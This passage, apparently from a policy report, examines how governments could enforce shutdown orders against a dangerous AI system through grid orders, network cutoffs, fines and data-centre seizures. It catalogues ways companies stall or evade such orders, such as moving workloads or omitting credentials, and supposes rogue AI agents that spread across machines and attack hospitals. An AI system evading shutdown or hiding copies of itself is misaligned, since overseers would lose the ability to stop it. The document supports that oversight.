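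In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, just before or during firm load shedding. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control and similar facilities. ERCOT asked for the order on 24 January, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it at 7:34 that evening. A federal agency can therefore act within a day when the statute is clear and the grid operator wants the order.

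Similar orders for PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, followed on 26 January. The Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. PJM had requested the authority, which Energy Central's *DOE expands use of emergency orders amid winter freeze* describes as including a plan to move volunteer data centres onto their own generators. During a heatwave in May, PJM obtained another such order, which allowed it to work through the companies that own the local lines (Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026)).

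The main worry companies recorded was liability. Diesel generators pollute, and permits limit how long they can run. NRG Energy, which owns power plants covered by one of the January orders, asked the Department of Energy on 30 January to confirm that obeying would not count against its environmental limits. The Federal Power Act already protects companies that comply, but NRG wanted this in writing. The department's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026) gave that assurance on 4 February, nearly two days after the order NRG had asked about ended, and applied it to the data centre orders too. A data centre owner that receives a shutdown order will have similar questions about its customers' contracts and will want answers before it acts.

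All of these powers rest on the assumption that the data centre will keep computing. Nearly every feature of a good response to a grid emergency is therefore unhelpful when the aim is to stop an AI system.

| | Grid emergency | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Take demand off the grid | End the computing |
| Switching to generators | Complies with the order | Defeats it |
| Advance notice | Helps staff prepare | May warn the agent |
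| Choice of customer | Any large one will do | A particular customer, perhaps a few racks |
| Speed | Gradual, to keep the voltage steady | Immediate |
| End of the order | When supply recovers | When somebody decides the system is safe |

An official watching the electricity meter would see the same fall in demand whether the computers had stopped or switched to diesel. PJM is planning a further scheme with the same limitation, because operators that lose grid power will fall back on diesel. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, a company blog, says that from June 2027 PJM will cut off data centres of 50 megawatts or more during shortages, with between 30 minutes and a few days of warning, and compensate them for the lost supply.

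The Energy Secretary might still try to use the emergency power against an AI system. The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers shortages of electricity and, in the words of the January order, "other causes". That phrase could be read broadly, but the orders the section permits are narrower, because they concern the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". It would require a strained reading to turn a power to supply electricity into a power to withhold it from one customer because of how its software behaves.

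### When a grid operator may refuse

Grid control room staff are willing to cut customers off. Mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require grid operators to have plans for manual load shedding, and operators train to use them. They shed load to prevent a larger blackout, so an instruction to disconnect a customer when electricity is plentiful would lack the usual justification.

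Grid operators also have cause to worry about sudden drops in demand. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports that the July 2026 event caused voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. PJM is now considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief faults. An operator who has just spent months on that problem may not welcome an order to disconnect a data centre abruptly.

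Cutting power to a single building poses little danger to the grid. A site drawing 100 megawatts accounts for less than 3% of what PJM lost in July, and PJM coped with the earlier events, which each involved less than 2,000 megawatts. A 2.5-gigawatt campus, the size of Oracle's planned Project Jupiter in New Mexico, would pose a greater danger, though Jupiter's developers intend to power it from fuel cells on the site.

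NERC's standards also set out when an operator may decline an instruction. Each region has a reliability coordinator, which has a view of the whole network and authority over the other operators. Under standards IRO-001 and TOP-001, a utility must follow an operating instruction from its coordinator or transmission operator unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It may not refuse because it thinks the instruction is unwise, and if it can't comply, it must tell whoever gave the instruction.

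These rules require strict obedience, but they are poorly suited to a shutdown order. An official at the Department of Homeland Security is not a reliability coordinator, so the duty to obey doesn't extend to that official's instructions. The official could ask the coordinator to pass the instruction on, but the coordinator's job is to keep the grid reliable, and disconnecting a customer that is causing no problems does nothing for that. If the coordinator agreed anyway, the utility could still decline, citing state rules on disconnecting customers. An operator who refused would probably be following the rules.

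Refusal under these standards is at least easier to respond to than stalling, because the utility has to report it. The official would learn within minutes that the power was still on and could try something else.

### The network companies

Cutting the network from outside avoids the problem of backup generators, because a data centre depends on outside carriers for its internet connection. Network engineers are also better prepared than grid operators. They routinely discard traffic to or from particular addresses to stop attacks that flood a website with requests, and can do so within minutes. Many carriers' contracts let them suspend a customer that attacks others, so they may not need a government order.

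Cutting a data centre's network is difficult because so many companies may be involved. A large colocation building may have connections to dozens of carriers, as well as private links to other sites, and Colgan and colleagues stress that missing a single path can make cutting the others useless. Shutting down the whole internet would avoid having to find every path, but in a paper for RAND, Vermeer expects that this would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not stop a rogue AI completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes.

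The narrower approach has a precedent. In November 2008 two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut off McColo, a hosting company in California whose customers controlled networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. The carriers acted without a court order, after a Washington Post reporter sent them evidence. Worldwide spam volume fell by more than half almost at once. A few days later McColo got back online for some hours through a third carrier, and its customers used the time to move control of their networks to servers in other countries.

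## How companies delay, narrow or resist an order

When two carriers cut McColo off, it connected through a third. A company that receives a shutdown order can similarly avoid fully obeying it. Open refusal invites punishment, but a company that asks questions, takes its time or reads the order literally may escape punishment, because honest companies do these things too.

The table lists six responses that lie between obedience and open refusal. Each has an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a warning sign that an official or a reporter could look for.

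| Response | Innocent explanation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | The order is vague or names the wrong system | New questions follow every answer |
| Reading the order narrowly | The law covers only part of what officials want | The company doesn't tell officials what it left running |
| Complying in form only | Staff misunderstood the purpose | The result is useless, and a useful one would have been just as easy |
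| Complying slowly | The work is hard, or dangerous to rush | The company does similar work much faster for its own purposes |
| Going to court | The company believes the order is unlawful | It keeps the system running without asking a judge to suspend the order |
| Moving the activity elsewhere | The company changed suppliers for another reason | The move restores what the order stopped, and the company doesn't report it |

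It also helps to check whether the company carries out the part of the order it accepts. If it doubts whether two of ten servers belong to a rogue agent, it can switch off the other eight while it waits for an answer.

These signs can mislead. Anthropic had no written order to obey for most of the afternoon of 12 June 2026, although its hours of argument with officials that day look like foot-dragging.

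Slow compliance may be the hardest tactic to punish. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, and a reluctant company can describe many delays as technical defects. However, the bill also counts interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident, and it doesn't explicitly require the interference to come from the AI, so interference by the company might count too.

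### Lavabit's encryption keys

Ladar Levison, the owner of a small American email company called Lavabit, tried several of these responses within six weeks. On 28 June 2013 a judge ordered Lavabit to help the FBI record when and with whom one customer exchanged emails, but not the emails' contents. The dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014).

| Date in 2013 | Government or court | Levison |
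|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Obtains the order, then a second one that warns of criminal contempt | Tells agents he does not intend to comply |
| Next eleven days | FBI asks repeatedly to talk | Ignores the requests |
| 13 July | Rejects his offer, because it needs the data in real time and could not check it | Offers to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days |
| 16 July | Obtains a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys | Agrees to let the FBI install its recording device, but withholds the keys it needs |
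| 1 August | Judge orders him to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day | |
| 2 August | Asks for a standard electronic file by the morning of 5 August | Supplies an 11-page printout in 4-point type, largely illegible |
| 5 August | Judge imposes a penalty of $5,000 a day | |
| 7 August | | Hands over the keys, then closes Lavabit |

Levison had good reason to object to handing over Lavabit's keys. The company used the same five pairs for all of its 400,000 or so customers, so the keys that would let the FBI follow one person's traffic could expose everyone else's. This might explain why he offered to collect the data himself, but not why he printed the keys in tiny type, since a legible printout and an electronic file would have exposed his customers equally.

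Because of the delay, investigators permanently lost six weeks of data, and Levison may have lost his best legal argument. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the law lets the government demand encryption keys, because Levison had not properly raised the point in the lower court.

An AI company could resist an order to hand over an agent's logs by supplying thousands of scanned pages that nobody can search. Officials would notice that, but they might not notice if a list of the agent's credentials left out one in ten.

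### Companies that comply on paper

Companies can comply only in form without meaning to cheat. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work. According to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the act never clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what it required. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These symbolic structures, as Edelman called them, showed that the employer took the law seriously, whether or not it changed how it hired or promoted people.

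In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges then came to accept such procedures as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law meant. She called this process legal endogeneity. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor who reviewed the book, picked out three things that encourage symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear way to measure results, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for the company.

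A one-off emergency order fits this theory only in part. The order may well be ambiguous, and a lawyer will probably interpret it, but the result can be very easy to measure. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, any customer could find out within seconds whether the model still worked, so a compliance office could not have hidden a failure to withdraw it.

Symbolic compliance also takes time to develop, and an order that has to take effect the same night leaves no time for it. An earlier study, Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, followed the spread of formal procedures for treating employees fairly through 52 organisations after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Judges, too, need to see many similar cases before they start deferring to a company's procedures.

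The theory is more useful for the years before an emergency. The US bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and the government's cybersecurity agency would publish voluntary standards for doing so. A company could write a shutdown policy, appoint a responsible officer and hold a yearly drill on a test server without learning whether it could stop its main product during heavy use. If the agency accepted such drills as proof and wrote them into its standards, companies would in effect be deciding what counts as compliance, much as the employers Edelman studied did.

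### Deleting a model and swearing to it

The theory also fits orders to delete a model, because outsiders can't easily measure the result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first imposed such an order on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. There is a fuller public record of its 2021 order against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever.

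The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading customers about how it used their photos for facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed even partly from biometric information about the app's users. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could ask for records and interview staff who agreed to talk, but the order did not require an outsider to examine the company's computers.

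A year later the company, by then called Paravision, filed a compliance report. Its only sentence on the deletion said that the company had already sent the FTC its sworn statements. Paravision attached about thirty forms in which employees acknowledged receiving the order. The public report is therefore much stronger evidence that employees received the order than that the company deleted the models.

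Paravision's report shows only that the company swore it had destroyed the algorithms, so the law firm Mintz (2024) goes too far when it concludes that the report "demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms". Nothing suggests that Paravision lied. Its chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury, and the company wrote that it had not trained the technology it sold on the app's data, so it had little reason to keep the old models. The FTC agreed to publish the report only after an advocacy group asked, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

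The FTC later imposed deletion orders on WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. WW also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

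A sworn statement is more reliable when an order concerns a product on public sale, because customers will notice if the product comes back. It is much less reliable when the order is to stop using a model inside the company, because the executive who signs may not know that a researcher still has a copy of the weights on a drive.

### X and Starlink in Brazil

On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered internet providers to block the social network X because it had refused to name a legal representative in the country. One provider was Starlink, a satellite internet company with more than 250,000 Brazilian customers. Elon Musk controlled both X and Starlink. De Moraes had already frozen Starlink's bank accounts to cover X's unpaid fines, which exceeded $3 million.

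Starlink informally told Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, that it would not block X until the judge reversed course (ABC News, *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*). It had also appealed against the freeze, but another judge rejected the appeal (Fortune, 2024). Anatel's chairman then warned on television that Starlink could lose its licence (MercoPress, *Starlink not banning X in Brazil*, 2024), and an Anatel board member said the agency could eventually seize equipment from Starlink's 23 ground stations.

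On 3 September, Starlink complied with the order to block X in Brazil, one day after telling the regulator it would not, according to Reuters' *Starlink backtracks, complies with order blocking X in Brazil, says regulator* (2024). It continued to call the freeze on its accounts illegal and to challenge it in court. De Moraes later had 18.35 million reais transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts to the treasury and then unfroze the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

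Starlink refused to block X to gain leverage in a separate dispute over its frozen money, and never claimed that blocking was technically difficult. It had a reasonable case in that dispute. Some legal experts questioned whether a judge could freeze one company's money to pay another's fines merely because the same man controlled both. Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, also objected in a letter to Anatel (Carr 2024). But Starlink could make these arguments just as well while blocking X, as it did from 3 September.

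X became reachable again in Brazil about two weeks later, after it had updated its app and begun sending traffic through new suppliers, including Cloudflare, which relays data between websites and their visitors. Almeida (2024), in *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention*, reports that Anatel saw "a deliberate intention to disobey" and that de Moraes threatened a fine of 5 million reais (about $920,000) a day.

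An X spokesperson quoted by The Brasilians said the company had restored service in Brazil by accident when it switched operators, which it did because the ban had cut its staff off from the equipment it used to serve the rest of Latin America. MyJoyOnline reported that an association of internet providers noticed X moving back to its previous operator the next day.

Both accounts fit the public facts. The accident is technically plausible, and X reversed the change quickly. But X apparently didn't warn Anatel before switching suppliers, though it must have known the switch might get around the block. Anatel said Cloudflare had actively helped it work out what had happened. Officials looking for an AI system that has moved may likewise get more help from the new supplier than from the company that moved it.

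### Telecom companies that obey and object

Mobile phone companies have long experience of shutdown orders, because governments often tell them to cut off internet access. The companies nearly always obey, because they need a licence to operate and their equipment and employees are within the government's reach.

Telenor, a company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar. It usually carried out the government's orders but disclosed them and explained where it disagreed. In March 2020 the government ordered operators to block 221 websites. Telenor at first read the order narrowly and left open 67 sites that officials had labelled "fake news". It said publicly that it had done so because it could not find a sufficient legal basis for blocking them, but it complied within weeks.

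After the army seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, the authorities ordered operators to block Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram, and then to cut off mobile internet. Telenor complied but objected publicly that the block on Twitter and Instagram was neither necessary nor proportionate. Two weeks after the coup, it announced that it could no longer publish the orders it received. In July it agreed to sell the business to M1, a Lebanese investment group, for $105 million. It later explained that the authorities were pressing it to activate surveillance equipment, which would have broken European sanctions.

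Leaving let Telenor avoid switching on the equipment, but its network and customer records passed to an owner with fewer objections. An AI company could similarly sell a model to a foreign buyer and truthfully report that it no longer runs the model.

Telecom companies' obedience is a poor guide to how an AI company would treat an order from an elected government. Myanmar's army could arrest Telenor's staff, whereas an American company that refuses an order can expect a hearing before being punished. But many people in Myanmar hoped Telenor would resist, while a company that kept a dangerous AI agent running could expect little public support.

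### When staff or customers reverse a decision

Company leaders who are determined to act still need their employees to go along. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

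The OpenAI dispute was about a dismissal rather than a shutdown, and the employees had money at stake because they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Still, they overturned a lawful decision without sabotaging anything. Resigning would do less to defeat a government's shutdown order, since the order would remain in force and fewer people would be left to run the model. Resignations could still do harm if officials needed the departing engineers to find an agent's copies and credentials.

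When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's own account only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

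OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw GPT-4o and no emergency that required it, so it could easily give in to angry customers. A company under a shutdown order can't simply do the same, but its customers' anger gives it a reason to ask for exemptions or interpret the order as narrowly as possible. OpenAI could also wait until most users had lost interest, but waiting isn't safe when a model is already dangerous.

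### How large a fine of $20 million a day is

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is about $274 million a day. If each company earned half, the maximum fine would be about 15% of its daily revenue.

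Few orders would stop everything a company sells, so comparing the fine with the company's total revenue makes the fine look smaller than it should. A company that obeys loses the revenue from the model it stops, minus whatever those customers spend on its other models instead. That model's revenue is therefore a better guide to whether obeying would cost the company less than the fine. The table is based on the assumption that the company earns $137 million a day and keeps half of the stopped model's revenue because customers switch to its other models.

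| Stopped model's share of company revenue | Model's daily revenue | Daily revenue lost by obeying | Maximum daily fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14 million | $7 million | $20 million |
| 30% | $41 million | $21 million | $20 million |
| 60% | $82 million | $41 million | $20 million |

On these assumptions, the maximum fine exceeds the lost revenue only if the model brings in less than about 29% of total revenue. A company's newest model could easily bring in more. Obeying costs somewhat less than the lost revenue, because the company no longer has to pay for the model's computing power, but it costs more than that if customers leave for a competitor and never come back.

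The company might also expect to pay less than the maximum. The Secretary of Homeland Security could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and a chance at a hearing, and would have to consider whether it had tried in good faith to comply and whether it had disclosed the violation itself. A company that saw an even chance of paying the full amount would expect to pay $10 million a day on average.

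Defiance would be far riskier for a smaller company. The bill's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company just above that threshold, with no other business, could lose two weeks' revenue for each day it defied an order.

### Pressures other than fines

Companies often fear other consequences more than fines. Starlink refused to block X even after a judge had frozen its accounts over X's fines, but it changed its mind after officials threatened its licence. Levison's penalty had reached at most about $10,000 when he handed over Lavabit's keys, but a judge had also warned him of possible criminal contempt. In June 2026 Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties while preparing to sell shares to the public.

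The AI Kill Switch Act contains no criminal penalties of its own. It would let the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order. Executives who then defied the court could go to jail for contempt. A company that sells to the government would also have to consider its contracts.

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to comply with an order or to resist it. Most AI companies would not want the public to think they had kept a dangerous system running. But a company whose customers value its independence may gain from a public fight with the government. Lavabit sold privacy, and Levison wrote on its website that he was closing the company rather than "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

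Going to court is legitimate and sometimes the only way to correct an official's mistake. The company may be the only party that knows enough about the system to show that the order is wrong. Officials should worry more about whether the system keeps running during the case than about the lawsuit itself. Under the bill, a company must obey an order while the Secretary reconsiders it, and a request for reconsideration is automatically denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days.

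This arrangement protects the public when an order is justified, but a mistaken order could be expensive for the company because the bill provides no compensation for revenue lost before a court strikes the order down. A company with a strong case against the order therefore still has a reason to stall.

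## Inspectors, police and the seizure of AI hardware

If a company stalls for too long, officials may stop waiting for its engineers and send police to take the machines. Police know how to enter a building and control who comes and goes, but few have worked in a data centre. They would need help from people who have at almost every step of a seizure, and the nearest experts often work for the company the police are searching.

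### From the first trace to the guard on the door

The table follows an imagined seizure of racks that are running a dangerous agent in a large colocation data centre.

| Step | What police or inspectors usually can't do alone | Whom they must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Trace the agent's traffic to a building | Internet carriers, cloud companies |
| Get legal authority | Describe the machines precisely enough for a judge | Prosecutors, the building's owner |
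| Enter | Get past locked zones without setting off alarms or fire suppression | The building's security staff |
| Identify the machines | Match a customer or a job to rack numbers | The owner's operations staff, the customer's engineers |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the working memory of a running server | Forensic specialists, the customer's engineers |
| Remove or disable | Disconnect power, cables and liquid cooling safely | Data centre technicians |
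| Guard | Block remote access and notice tampering | Technicians, network staff |

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI by its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. An address usually leads to a company's network rather than a particular rack, so investigators then have to question the company. If the AI has spread to many machines, tracing it may be impossible.

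In the United States, a search warrant has to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized, and it normally requires evidence of a crime. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, lawyers could dispute whether anyone committed a crime. Police may enter without a warrant if waiting would endanger lives, but they may have to justify that to a judge afterwards.

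Misidentifying machines can harm people unconnected to the case. In June 2011 FBI agents investigating one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, and took servers that dozens of DigitalOne's customers relied on. Several unrelated websites went offline. The company's chief executive suspected that the agents had mistaken each rack for a single server.

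Finding the right machines could be harder still with an AI agent, because cloud software moves jobs between servers. The customer's engineers know best where a job is running, but they may be under suspicion themselves. Police can check the engineers' account against power and network readings from the servers' owner, who has less reason to protect the agent.

Switching off a server wipes its working memory and can lock its encrypted drives, because the key was in that memory. Someone has to copy the memory first, while the AI agent may still be running.

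Removing the hardware is slow. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes and connects to the building's cooling pipes. Police would probably leave most of the machines in place, have technicians disconnect them and seal the room, which they would then have to guard. A single round-the-clock post takes more than four officers, each working 40 hours a week. Guards also can't see remote logins. Many servers contain a small management computer that stays on when the server is off and can restart it over the network, so a technician has to unplug that too.

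### Six hundred officers for two hundred servers

In September 2019 German police raided a data centre that its owners called the CyberBunker, in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach. They accused the operators of hosting drug markets and other criminal websites. More than 600 personnel took part, including the elite unit GSG 9, according to DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019). The building had iron doors and went five floors underground, and police also had to break through digital protections.

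Police seized roughly 200 servers and arrested seven people. DatacenterDynamics reports that police caught them away from the site, at a local restaurant and in a town near Frankfurt, which made it harder for the suspects to wipe the machines.

The raid was short compared with the work that followed. Computer Weekly's *German police seize darkweb servers from datacentre housed in ex-NATO bunker* reported that sifting the data could take years. The trial of eight defendants ended more than two years after the raid. *Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) reported that by then prosecutors had opened 227 cases against the bunker's customers and had to drop most of them because they could not identify the customers.

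The police used three people for every server they took, but the size of the force depended mostly on the bunker's defences and the number of suspects. Staff at an AI company's data centre will probably let the police in, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how many officers a seizure there would need. For a site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, it would give 37,500.

The German police had an easier job in two other ways. They regarded the whole site as criminal, so they could take every server without asking which customer it belonged to. They had also investigated for months or longer before entering the site, whereas officials might have only a few hours to stop an AI agent that is attacking hospitals.

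### California's list of gun owners

A single raid is weak evidence of whether enforcers can keep up with a steady flow of seizures. California has tried to keep up with such a flow since 2006. Its Armed and Prohibited Persons System lists people who bought guns legally, later lost the right to own them (for example, after a felony conviction) and haven't given them up.

According to the California Department of Justice (2026), in 2025 its agents made 26,000 contacts with individuals, closed 8,667 cases and recovered 1,437 guns, or about one gun for every 18 contacts. The number of guns was almost the same as in 2023 and well under half the 2017 peak of 3,685.

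The list has hardly shrunk. CalMatters reported in 2021 that it held 24,000 people, more than double the number in 2008. A news story on the state's report for 2023, *Despite modest progress, California still lists more than 23,000 prohibited gun owners*, reported only a slight drop. The state removed 10,746 people from the list in 2025. At that rate it would clear 23,000 names in just over two years if nobody were added, but new convictions and court orders keep adding people. Removal doesn't always mean that agents recovered a gun, since people also leave the list when their ban expires or they die.

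CalMatters blames a chronically understaffed unit of state agents. Flaws in the database frustrate many local police departments, which leave the work to that unit. Daily Journal's *Backlog data absent on gun seizures from ineligible owners* (2023) mentions dozens of agents. If there were 50 in 2025, each averaged about 520 contacts that year, or roughly two every working day, and recovered 29 guns.

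California's backlog of gun seizures is a poor guide to how police would cope with a data centre. A gun is easy to hide in a house, and its owner can claim to have sold it, while a data centre with 100,000 chips is visible from the road. The backlog is more relevant to searches for copies of a model's weights or for a few servers in a rented office, which are also easy to hide.

### Which sheriff gets the call

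Other gun seizures depend on local police, and American police differ widely in how often they use the same power. Under a red-flag law, a judge can order someone who seems dangerous to give up their guns temporarily. PERF's *Implementing extreme risk protection orders* (2025) notes that police often both request the order and collect the guns.

Florida's extreme risk firearm law applies statewide, but Julie Ward and colleagues found that some counties used it heavily while others filed few petitions. They examined more than 8,600 petitions that police filed in 65 counties between March 2018 and December 2021, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study finds Florida's extreme risk firearm law applied differently across counties* (2026). Local resources, training or police practices may explain the gap, according to the University of Michigan's *Application of Florida extreme risk firearm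 law varies widely across counties*. Lisa Geller, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, similarly cited awareness, procedures and local leaders in comments to The Trace (2024).

Rates also differ between states. *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, by the gun-control campaign group Everytown, gives 40.5 cases per 100,000 people in Connecticut and 16.9 in Florida. State laws differ on who can ask for an order, which may explain part of the gap.

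Some sheriffs object to the policy itself. In 2019 Steve Reams, the sheriff of Weld County, Colorado, said he would go to jail rather than enforce the state's new red-flag law.

Most of this variation concerns whether police ask for an order at all. With a shutdown order, an official elsewhere has already made that decision, so local police have less room to do nothing. But there are few very large AI sites, and each lies in one county. An official who needs to enter a particular building has to rely on that county's sheriff, who may be less willing to help than the average sheriff. The sheriff is usually elected, and the data centre may be the county's biggest taxpayer. Federal agents could go instead, but they might arrive hours later and would still want local officers to close the roads.

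### Inspectors who go by the book

Inspectors have a different kind of discretion, because they decide what counts as compliance. Suppose an order requires disconnecting racks 14 to 30, and the manager says that rack 22 runs a hospital's patient records and has no link to the agent. A strict inspector will insist on disconnecting all the racks, while a flexible one may leave rack 22 running, even though the manager's claim may be false.

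*Going by the Book* (1982), by the American scholars Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, explains why inspectors so often interpret rules strictly. Critics had accused regulators of being too friendly with industry, and legislators responded with detailed rules that left inspectors less discretion. An inspector who overlooked a violation could expect blame if someone was later hurt, but few people would complain about an unnecessary citation. Inspectors therefore cited factories for breaches that endangered nobody.

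Bardach and Kagan argued that this strictness backfires because managers who feel unfairly treated do the minimum and stop volunteering information. Losing that information would be serious at an AI site, where an inspector may not know about a backup connection unless a technician mentions it.

An inspector can be strict without making threats. The political scientists Peter May and Søren Winter studied municipal inspectors who enforced environmental rules on Danish farms. They described an inspector's style by its formalism, meaning how closely the inspector sticks to rules and procedures, and its coercion, meaning how readily the inspector threatens penalties. In an AI shutdown, a formal but unthreatening inspector could ask to see every rack named in the order and explain what proof she needs.

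In a 2001 study of Danish farmers, Winter and May found that knowing the rules was critical to compliance. A sense of duty and the wish for other people's approval mattered as much as calculations about punishment. The farmers had years to learn what inspectors expected. Staff who receive their first shutdown order will know much less, so an inspector who explains the order clearly may get more compliance than one who threatens them.

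### Threats or persuasion in an emergency

The deterrence view of enforcement is that companies obey when the expected penalty exceeds what they gain by disobeying. The cooperative view is that most companies will comply if regulators advise them and give them time. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite combined the two in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposed a pyramid of sanctions. Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the company resists and moves back down when it cooperates.

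The pyramid works best when regulator and company expect to meet again. Suppose a company gains g by cheating today, and the regulator's harsher treatment then costs it L at each later dealing. If it expects n later dealings, it will cooperate as long as:

nL > g

With g at $10 million and L at $2 million, the company cooperates if it expects more than five further dealings. If it expects none, future goodwill gives it no reason to obey. The regulator then needs an immediate penalty F, imposed with probability q, such that qF > g.

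By this reasoning, threats suit a one-off emergency better than patience does. Climbing the pyramid is also slow, since officials who allowed a day at each of its six levels would take five days to reach the top. Threats give people a reason to help, but they may not lead technicians to volunteer information that police need and haven't thought to ask for. Officers could combine the two approaches by arriving with a warrant and asking politely for help.

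Persuasion should work better on the biggest AI companies because they deal with the government often, even if they have never received a shutdown order before. They want contracts, licences and a say in future rules. A shell company that rents servers under a false name has almost no such dealings.

### What chip inspections reveal about capacity

The existing work closest to inspecting AI hardware is enforcing US export controls on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to check that buyers still have controlled goods and are using them as they said they would.

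The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes very few visits to check exports after delivery. In fiscal year 2024, the US sent about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS selected 174 for a check, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026). The auditors also found that 99 of 642 checks over five years were still open, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS's software can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the files one at a time.

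With so few checks, fines are a weak deterrent. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the official who runs the enforcement unit, gives the maximum civil penalty as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If a smuggler makes a 20% profit on a large shipment, the expected fine exceeds that profit only when the chance of paying the maximum is above 10%. The real chance of getting caught is surely higher than one in 10,000, because staff pick out risky shipments and use tips and sales records. Smugglers can also go to prison. Still, Peters told Congress that the fines were too small to deter.

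BIS is growing, though from a low base.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The earliest figure for officials abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It may count slightly different jobs from the later figures, which Kessler gave to Congress in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He said that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that his staff had more cases than they could handle. He was asking for money at the time, but his critics agree that the bureau is struggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained in a letter that month that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Heritage Foundation's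 *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that at one point a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

An officer who reaches a warehouse may not be able to tell whether the servers in it are real. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York allege that three men sent servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that bought $2.5 billion worth of them. The men allegedly hid this by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but didn't work.

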